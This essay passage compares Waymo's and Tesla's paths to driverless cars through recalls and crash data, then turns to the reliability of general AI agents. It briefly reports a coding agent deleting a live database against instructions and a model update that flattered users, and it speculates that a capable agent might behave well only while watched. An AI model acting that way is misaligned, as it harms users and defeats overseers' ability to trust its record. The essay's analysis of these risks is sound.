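Waymo was doing what the invented taxi company did when it parked its cars because of snow. It could lower the risk before it knew how to fix the fault, and it could change how the whole fleet operated within a day of a single incident. That would be harder for a company whose customers own their cars and expect to use them everywhere.

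However, the restriction did not make the cars any better at stopping for deep water. It works only if Waymo can predict where floods are likely, and weather forecasts cannot predict flooding from a burst water main.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off.

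NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release made the cars worse at waiting for school buses in cities where they were already operating. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next, so it could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

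Even a rare fault mattered in a fleet this large. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report about a car in Atlanta that drove around the front of a bus near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during drop-off and pick-up. Waymo declined and said its cars now handled these situations better than human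 drivers.

Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American transport accident investigator, records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. That fits Waymo's argument that people often break this rule too. The incident also shows that a car can stop safely to ask a human for help and still get the wrong answer.

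Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo had relied on the fix and left its cars on the same streets, whereas in the flood case it kept them away from the danger while it worked on a repair. Avoiding schools for an hour or two a day would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected children even if the fix did not work.

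### Opening and closing the freeways

Waymo had similar trouble after it extended its service to freeways. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

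Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started reopening freeways on 25 June. The fix did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. By then three cars had entered roadworks on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the operation an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too. It recalled 4,488 cars, with the freeway ban as a temporary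 remedy.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents, so they would not have raised its crash rate. The state still had good reason to act, because people were working in some of those lanes. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

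A year after opening freeway rides to the public, Waymo had withdrawn from all freeways but still served ordinary streets as before. A developer on the narrow-first path can undo one extension without closing the whole service. But Waymo had approved freeway driving through its own process at launch and again in June, and both times its cars later entered closed lanes. More than 100 million miles of driving, nearly all of it on ordinary streets, had not shown how the cars would behave among freeway cones. Waymo learned that from incidents on public roads, and the narrow-first path is supposed to make such incidents rare.

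### General models inside a narrow product

Waymo's software has become more general while its permitted scope has stayed limited. Early self-driving cars used separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models because so many separate parts became too hard to maintain as the service grew.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a central model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensing) so that the car can react quickly. The slow part is a vision-language model, which can connect images with knowledge expressed in words. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general AI model, and then refined it on driving data.

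The slow part, a vision-language model, helps with scenes that rarely appear in driving data. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the model can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. It is too slow to control the steering. Another component takes information from both parts, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" to do nearly as well. Waymo also uses the same central model to build a simulator for practice and a "critic" that searches driving records for mistakes. Sharing a model saves work, but the critic may miss the same things as the driver. Drexler's services would face the same risk if they shared a model.

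A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The central model makes this easier by producing an explicit list of objects and lanes that other software can check. A validation layer lets a company use a general model without trusting all of its output. But the layer can enforce a lane closure only if some part of the system has detected it, and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do so. The layer also uses AI, so it may make mistakes that a short list of fixed rules would not.

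General knowledge has not made unusual scenes easy for Waymo's cars either. Waymo gives a police officer's hand signals as an example of where the vision-language model helps, but in November 2026 it issued a recall over how its cars respond to such signals. Claims Journal reported that one car followed an officer's directions and was in a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer.

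Waymo therefore still limits what its cars may do, but it no longer trains them narrowly. They get some of their common sense from Gemini, which Google developed on the general-first path. Gemini cannot explain the whole safety record, though, because Google did not release it until December 2023, and Waymo's crash rate that year was already 57% below that of human drivers in the IIHS data.

### Cruise

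Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless cars inside limited areas, mostly in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car also hit the pedestrian and stopped, but then dragged them along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise ended its driverless service that month, and NHTSA later penalised it for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand.

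It is hard to know whether Cruise's cars were generally worse than Waymo's. In 2023, Cruise's cars had 38 driverless crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, and Waymo's had 16, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to compare their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars may have been the main cause of 9 of their 41 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's of 10 of their 64. These numbers are too small to show much of a difference.

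Cruise's history shows that starting in a small area does not by itself make a company careful or open about its failures. Waymo's record alone gives too favourable a picture of the strategy, because Waymo is the company that survived. Uber gave up its driverless programme after a test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in 2018. A fair estimate of how well the strategy works would include all three companies, but only Waymo has published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

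## Driver assistance everywhere, then driverless: Tesla

Unlike Waymo, Tesla began by selling driver assistance for almost any road. Its system is general in where it can drive, but it is still narrow AI because driving is its only task. Since January 2026, Tesla has also run taxis with no human supervisor in the car, though its driverless record is much shorter than Waymo's.

### The case for starting everywhere

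Tesla's customers pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, although it isn't finished. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). At an illustrative price of $100 a month, those subscriptions would bring in about $2.1 billion a year. Tesla therefore depends less on its investors' patience than Cruise did on General Motors' patience.

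Tesla's cars also encounter rare situations far more often than a small fleet can. Tesla counts more than three million of its vehicles in the United States and estimates that people drive them manually for over 30 billion miles a year. Waymo covers about four million miles a week (Basenor, *Tesla Robotaxi Miles*, 2026), or roughly 200 million a year. Something that happens once in 100 million miles would happen to Tesla's cars 300 times a year and to Waymo's twice. Tesla can learn from those events even when its software isn't driving, because the cameras can record what the human does.

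Cameras are cheap, and Tesla already fits them to every car. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told investors in July 2026 that experts had wrongly insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter, more than a hundred times the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall. If the software became good enough to drive those cars without a human, Tesla could turn them into a driverless fleet with an update.

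The plan relies on one driving model that works anywhere. Elluswamy expects the time it takes to launch in a new city to shrink towards zero, until Tesla opens whole states at once. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the same argument in January 2025, when he called the software "a generalized AI solution" that needs no high-precision local maps. Understanding AI's *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's* cast doubt on how much maps matter. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, had said that mapping was not a significant factor in the company's expansion, and Waymo's cars can collect fresh map data as they drive.

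A wide release could also do more good at first than a small, excellent service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people crash four times per million miles. A system that prevents 10% of crashes over 20 billion miles would prevent 8,000 crashes, while one that prevents 80% over 200 million miles would prevent 640. This is only true if driver assistance prevents crashes when real owners use it.

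### Safety with the owner watching

Tesla compares cars on FSD with Teslas that people drive manually. This is sensible because both groups have similar bodies, brakes and sensors. But owners decide when to switch FSD on, and they may use it more on easier roads. They also correct its mistakes. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the owner together, not how safely the software would drive alone.

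Federal data are less favorable to Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by the analyst Brad Munchen, counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which Teslas were using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. Such crashes rose 160% from the year before on highways and 186% on other roads, both much faster than subscriptions.

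That does not show that the software got worse. Owners may be using it for more of their driving, and the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City streets are harder, so this alone could raise the average crash rate. Some of the 950 crashes would also have happened with a human driving, and Tesla says there would have been more of them. Still, the count gives an idea of how many people can be involved when a developer releases an unfinished system everywhere.

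### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

In an August 2026 post, Waymo argued that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain but isn't. The post did not name Tesla, but Lambert read it as a direct rebuke of the company, and that reading is hard to dispute.

Waymo reasons that a human behind the wheel hides some of the problems. An attentive owner may slow down before the software has to deal with an awkward junction, or wave another driver through. The developer then records an uneventful trip and never learns what its software would have done. Waymo concludes that the only safe way to reach driverless operation is to build a system for that purpose and then make it more robust by running it with no one in the car.

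Two of Waymo's other lessons bear on Tesla's design. Waymo thinks cameras need to be combined with lidar and radar, because radar works in heavy rain or fog and lidar measures distances to the millimetre. It also distrusts networks that turn raw images directly into steering, because engineers can't easily find out why such a network made a mistake. Lambert describes Tesla's recent software as this kind of network, and says its updates often improve some things and make others worse.

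Waymo is a rival with an interest in this conclusion, but it also has relevant experience, because it tried and abandoned a system that needed its passengers to take over. Still, its argument supports a weaker claim than the slogan. Waymo drove more than 13 million test miles in California before it got its commercial driverless permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), so it plainly found miles with a safety driver useful. The disagreement is about whether a product designed for supervision is a good starting point, and Tesla's taxis have begun to test that.

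### From a monitor in the seat to an empty car

Tesla has often been too optimistic about when its cars would drive themselves. From 2016, it claimed that every new car had the hardware for full autonomy. In January 2025, Musk conceded that cars sold between 2019 and 2023 would need new computers. He also predicted that FSD would probably work without supervision in many parts of the country by the end of that year.

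The service that opened in Austin in June 2025 was much smaller, with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors aboard (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Tesla began removing the monitors from the taxis on 22 January 2026. At first it put them in a second car that followed the taxi (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). Later it relied on staff who could occasionally control the taxi remotely. By late July the driverless service had reached six cities in Texas and Florida. On 3 September the Cybercab, a two-door taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, started work in Austin. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards.

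Tesla's mileage announcements since July are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Total robotaxi miles without a human in the car |
|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| 30 September | About 2 million |
| 18 October | About 3.1 million |
| 2 December | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles |

Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether the last figure included supervised rides or testing. According to Basenor, Tesla's taxis had driven 2.4 million paid miles by the middle of 2026, of which only 380,000 were driverless. But the driverless total had been doubling about every four weeks since July, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 9.5 million by 2 December, so the announced figure could consist of driverless miles alone.

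Tesla has not yet made its customers' cars driverless, the step its strategy was supposed to make easy. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company now promises this for the following year. The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with the older computer.

### Fourteen crashes, none or twenty-four

Published accounts of the robotaxis' safety seem to contradict each other, mostly because they cover different cars and crashes.

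| Count | Period | Human in the car | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 crashes | First eight months, from June 2025 | Almost always | Every crash that Tesla had to report to NHTSA |
| 17 crashes | July 2025 to March 2026 | Yes | The same |
| No "notable" incidents | To 22 July 2026 | No | Whatever Tesla considers notable |
| 24 crashes | May to September 2026 | No, by Motorhead's count | Every crash that Tesla had to report to NHTSA |
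| No injuries or airbag deployments | To 18 October 2026 | No, according to Tesla | Injuries, airbags, and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists |

EVXL estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles when they reached 14 crashes, or one crash every 57,000 miles. How bad that is depends on the human benchmark:

- People have a crash that the police record about once every 500,000 miles, so the robotaxis crashed more than eight times as often. This comparison is unfair to Tesla, because the police never hear about many minor crashes.
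- Tesla's own estimate, which includes minor collisions, is one every 229,000 miles for human drivers. That makes the robotaxis four times worse.
- EVXL's estimate with unreported bumps included is one every 200,000 miles, which makes them 3.5 times worse.

Chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest of these gaps. With 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, the lowest true rate within the 95% interval is one crash every 105,000 miles. The monitors may also have prevented some crashes, in which case the software alone would have done worse.

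Many of the incidents were minor. Electrek's list of the first nine included hitting an animal at 27 mph, reversing into something at 6 mph and striking a fixed object in a parking lot, but also a collision with a cyclist. For months outsiders could not tell who was to blame, because Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026). Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* later put Tesla's system wholly or partly at fault in six of the 17 incidents recorded by then. Basenor is a vendor's blog, so its count deserves some caution.

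Waymo is a fairer comparison for Tesla than human drivers are, because it reports incidents under the same federal order. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in Austin by early 2026 and driven 6.34 million miles there by the previous September. That makes at most eight incidents per million miles, against about 17 for Tesla, even though Tesla had safety monitors in its cars.

Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in July referred only to driverless miles. Dow answered that government documents had listed at least 17 incidents by May, but according to Basenor all 17 happened with a monitor aboard, so they don't refute the claim. The claim also depends on what counts as "notable". Elluswamy acknowledged reported incidents and said that other road users had hit stationary Teslas. One month of federal data fits that description. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*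 (Alvarez, 2026) found two driverless incidents between mid-June and mid-July, and in both a human driver had hit a stopped or parked robotaxi with no passengers.

### Reconciling Tesla's report with the federal data

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October 2026. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives a total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over that distance.

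A fleet can have 24 reportable crashes and no airbag deployments if the crashes are gentle enough. But Tesla's count of zero injuries conflicts with Motorhead's 24 crashes, which include one in August or September that sent someone to hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, which covered eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the launch, points to a possible explanation. Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver. If the hospitalisation came from one of those trials, Tesla was right to leave it out of a report on driverless taxis. Otherwise, Tesla's zero is wrong or uses an unusual definition of an injury.

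DoNews lists California among the states where the cars drove the 3.1 million miles, but Motorhead notes that Tesla can't provide paid driverless rides there. Either a human was at the wheel for some of those miles, or the list of states is wrong.

Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control and driven the robotaxi into something, three of them since the monitors began to leave. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. These crashes are poor evidence about how well the software drives, though it makes sense to hold Tesla responsible for them, since its service depends on remote drivers.

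Motorhead also argues that the robotaxis are getting less safe, because driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was growing very fast, and the crash rate per mile fell. There were nine crashes in just under half a million driverless miles from May to July, or about 19 per million miles, and 15 in some 1.5 million miles in August and September, or about 10 per million. These counts are too small to establish that safety improved, but they don't support the claim that it got worse.

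### How much 3.1 million miles can show

If Tesla's figures are right, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.97 per million miles on the rate of each kind of event that has not happened. Dividing three by each human benchmark rate that Waymo publishes gives the distance a fleet must drive without that kind of event to show that it does better than human drivers.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Expected from human drivers in 3.1 million miles |
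|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 11.7 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 5.0 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 0.65 |

By this test, Tesla's driverless taxis have already done better than the benchmark for injuries and airbag deployments. The injury result holds even if Motorhead's hospitalisation is counted, since one injury crash in 3.1 million miles gives an upper limit of 1.5 per million miles. That is much better than would be expected from the early crash counts, but it is compatible with them, because a car that bumps into things at walking pace can crash often and cause few injuries.

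Tesla's record shows very little about serious injuries. Average human drivers would have about an even chance of going 3.1 million miles without a serious crash. Even if all 10 million miles in the December announcement were driverless and free of serious crashes, the upper limit on Tesla's rate would be 0.30 per million miles, still above the benchmark of 0.21. Tesla would need 14.3 million miles without a serious crash to bring that limit down to the benchmark, a distance it could pass within weeks if its fleet keeps growing at the same pace. A single serious crash would raise the requirement to about 23 million miles. To show that it matches Waymo's rate of about 0.01, Tesla would need roughly 300 million miles without a serious crash.

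Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police record a death or an incapacitating injury, so a crash that sends someone to hospital may not count. NHTSA's reports, for example, have a category for minor injuries that require hospitalisation.

The benchmark also fits Tesla imperfectly because it reflects the streets Waymo uses, many of them in San Francisco, whereas Tesla's taxis operate mostly in Texas and Florida. In Austin the benchmark for serious crashes is 0.17, which would require about 18 million miles. Tesla's service also closes from midnight to 6 a.m., which includes many of the hours when people drive drunk or exhausted, so a fair human benchmark would exclude that period too.

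In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as writing that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The IIHS study has since answered much of that question for Waymo. Tesla still needs a similar study, by researchers who can compare its cars' miles and crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets at the same hours.

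### Two services that look alike

Tesla's driverless service has come to resemble Waymo's. It operates within set areas, expands city by city, and has staff who help the cars remotely. Understanding AI predicted this in early 2025, before the service's first ride. It argued that a taxi company needs depots, support staff, permits and working relations with local fire and police departments, however well its cars drive.

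| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Set areas, with no freeways at present | Set areas, mostly in Texas and Florida | Almost any road where regulators allow it |
| Human help | Remote workers advise the car | Remote workers sometimes drive the car | The owner watches at all times |
| Size | 4,488 cars | About 1,300 cars, by a crowd-sourced count | 1.74 million subscriptions |
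| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Up to 10 million by December 2026 | None |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras |

Musk said in 2025 that the software already worked outside Austin and that Tesla was only being careful. If so, the robotaxis can drive in more places than Tesla lets them. He may be right, since related software drives customers' cars all over the country. But those cars have owners to correct them, so their trips don't show that the software could drive everywhere alone. According to Motorhead, the robotaxis also run a modified version of FSD, which suggests that Tesla needed more than the customers' version to do without a human driver.

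Remote driving is the clearest difference that remains between the two taxi services. Motorhead reviewed more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and found none in which a remote worker was driving. Tesla can use remote drivers and still qualify as Level 4, because a Level 4 car may stop and wait for help. In four of Tesla's five remote-driving crashes, the car had already stopped or could not proceed by itself. But Tesla's fleet needs people for some of the driving, and could need them more as it enters places where driving is harder.

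The "false summit" argument looks half right. Tesla did get from driver assistance to driverless taxis, which a strict reading of Waymo's claim would rule out unless those taxis turn out to be unsafe. But Tesla had to restrict the cars to small areas, adapt the software and spend months with monitors aboard, much as a narrow-first developer would. It could not skip that stage despite having millions of supervised cars on the road. Those cars may have shortened the stage, and the speed of Tesla's growth since July is some evidence that they did.

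### What two car companies can teach about AI

Comparing Waymo with Tesla is a poor test of the two paths because the companies differ in too many other ways. If Waymo's cars prove safer in the long run, the cause might be lidar and radar rather than the path it took. Similarly, Tesla's factories might be the reason if it expands faster. The companies also started years apart. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's taxis have taken about a year and a half, but Tesla launched them with far better chips and machine learning than Waymo had in 2009.

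Driving is a single task, so Tesla's success in a new city, like Waymo's, is little evidence of whether a model that has become reliable at writing code will be reliable at managing a hospital's supplies. A car's operating domain is also easy to define and enforce, because a map and a weather rule cover most of it. The requests that people might make of a general assistant have no equally simple boundary.

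Failures on the road are unusually easy to notice. A serious crash leaves damage, a police record and a federal report, and there are millions of records of crashes by human drivers for comparison. Even so, it takes some work to find out whether Tesla's driverless taxis have injured anyone. A general model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong legal advice may leave no record, and nobody knows how often human advisers make the same mistakes. So general-first developers outside driving will find it harder to show when their systems are ready to work without supervision.

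The last difference is that a very capable AI agent might be able to tell when people are checking its work, and behave well for that reason. A car's software does not plan around the person monitoring it from the front seat, so if that person gets out, it will make the same errors as before, and only the consequences will change. Waymo objects to supervised miles because a human may resolve hard situations before the software has to face them. The supervised record of a very capable agent could also be missing failures that the agent avoids only while someone is watching.

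## Adding reliability to general AI systems

Tesla put scope before reliability within a single task, driving. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done the same on a much larger scale. They release models that will attempt almost anything a person can describe in words, then work to make them fail less often.

### The case for generality first

Supporters of this order make four main claims:

1. A system needs broad knowledge to handle rare situations.
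2. Releasing models widely exposes their faults while the stakes are still low.
3. Researchers need capable models in order to develop safety methods that work on them.
4. Models become more reliable as they become more capable.

Waymo uses Gemini for scenes that its driving data hardly cover, which supports the claim about rare situations. But Waymo gets this benefit from broad training while still limiting where its cars may go. The need for broad knowledge is therefore a much stronger reason to train a system broadly than to release it for every use.

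OpenAI calls its policy of wide, gradual release "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explained that it at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It now expects a series of steadily better systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The company's own tests and a small trial had looked good, but users complained within days of the full release, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

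That fault was easy to notice and undo, but others are not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, describes how a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. As people give agents access to more of their work, the same kind of mistake does more damage.

The claim about safety research is right for some methods. For instance, researchers could not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning until there were models that reasoned at length in writing. But they can do much of this research before the models are released to the public, and it helps in the long run only if the methods also work on later models.

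The general-first path depends most on reliability rising with capability, because a developer who starts with a very wide scope relies on failures becoming rare across all of it.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 60 of the tasks and always fails on the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task. A test that runs each task once cannot distinguish them.

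Testers therefore run each task several times and calculate two scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers average these over all the tasks. With five attempts, the two agents look very different:

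| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |

If five customers make the same request to Agent B, there is an 8% chance that it serves all of them correctly. An airline would care more about that figure than about the 60%.

Narrowing an agent's scope is the better remedy for failures that recur on the same tasks, while repetition and checking are better for failures that happen at random. A company could make Agent A completely reliable by finding the 40 tasks it fails and excluding them, as the hypothetical taxi company did with snow. Excluding tasks would not help Agent B, which is equally likely to fail at any of them. It needs several attempts at each task and some way to recognise a correct one.

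Real agents fail in both ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its success rate would be 50%, its pass@6 about 66% and its pass^6 about 34%.

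### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most comprehensive study of this kind so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. These questions require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The second set came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

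They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made a fifth of the agent's tool calls fail. Twelve measures came out of this, in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, each time.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives rewording, new formats and broken tools.
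- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately, because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

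The overall score rose much more slowly than accuracy. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by causaLens, which sells agent software, gives figures from a February 2026 draft of the study. On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overall score rose by 0.03, a seventh as much. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, gives the ratio as one-half for GAIA and one-seventh for τ-bench, but seems to have swapped the two. The final version of the study, with newer models, still found moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

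In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while their reliability score concerns the nature of its failures. An agent that fails the same task every time, for example, gets full marks for consistency. A model whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% fails half as often, which makes it more reliable in the ordinary sense even if its score stays the same. The study therefore does not refute the claim that more capable models are more reliable, but it shows that their remaining failures have become only slightly easier to foresee.

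The separate measures differ a good deal:

| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same result each time | Little; smaller models often do as well or better |
| Coping with failed tools and new data formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Good on τ-bench for most leading models, but several lose much of their accuracy on GAIA |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clear improvement |
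| Higher confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong | Some improvement on τ-bench, none overall on GAIA |
| Obeying rules (τ-bench) | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The two rows about confidence are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one. Its confidence is right on average, but useless for deciding which answers a person should check. If it reported low confidence only on the 30% it gets wrong, a company could give just those tasks to people and let the agent do the rest. On GAIA, agents' confidence matches their overall success rate but doesn't help identify which tasks they fail.

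Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Larger models may be less consistent because they have more ways to solve a problem. This inconsistency is not a drawback in brainstorming, where people want variety.

These results have limits. The researchers used one set of agent software for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and better ones have come out since. τ-bench differs from GAIA in difficulty as well as scope, so its larger gains may not all come from its narrower range of actions.

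The team accepts the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would also be consistent, but only for an agent that never fails. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think the nature of the failures stops mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. They calculate that their score would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they do not expect this because, like Karpathy, they think each additional nine will be as hard as the last. Until then, companies should not assume that a more capable model is more reliable, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) advised the American standards agency.

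### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons test the claim more directly, because they depend on how often agents fail at tasks of each length. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

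Such headline figures normally refer to 50% success, and the horizon for 80% success is much shorter. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. So the model had an even chance of completing more than half a day's work but still failed about one in five half-hour tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a later estimate of about 4.9 hours for the 50% horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

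METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 27 minutes to about four and a half hours within a year. A model would then succeed four times out of five on tasks that Opus 4.5 completed about half the time. So on tasks like METR's, more capable models fail much less often.

The exact horizons are uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model of the data, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would hardly affect the trend, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version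 of the analysis.

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also take different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve far less to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. By this measure, the 80% horizon had only just passed the two-to-30-minute range with Opus 4.5, and its later growth took more real improvement.

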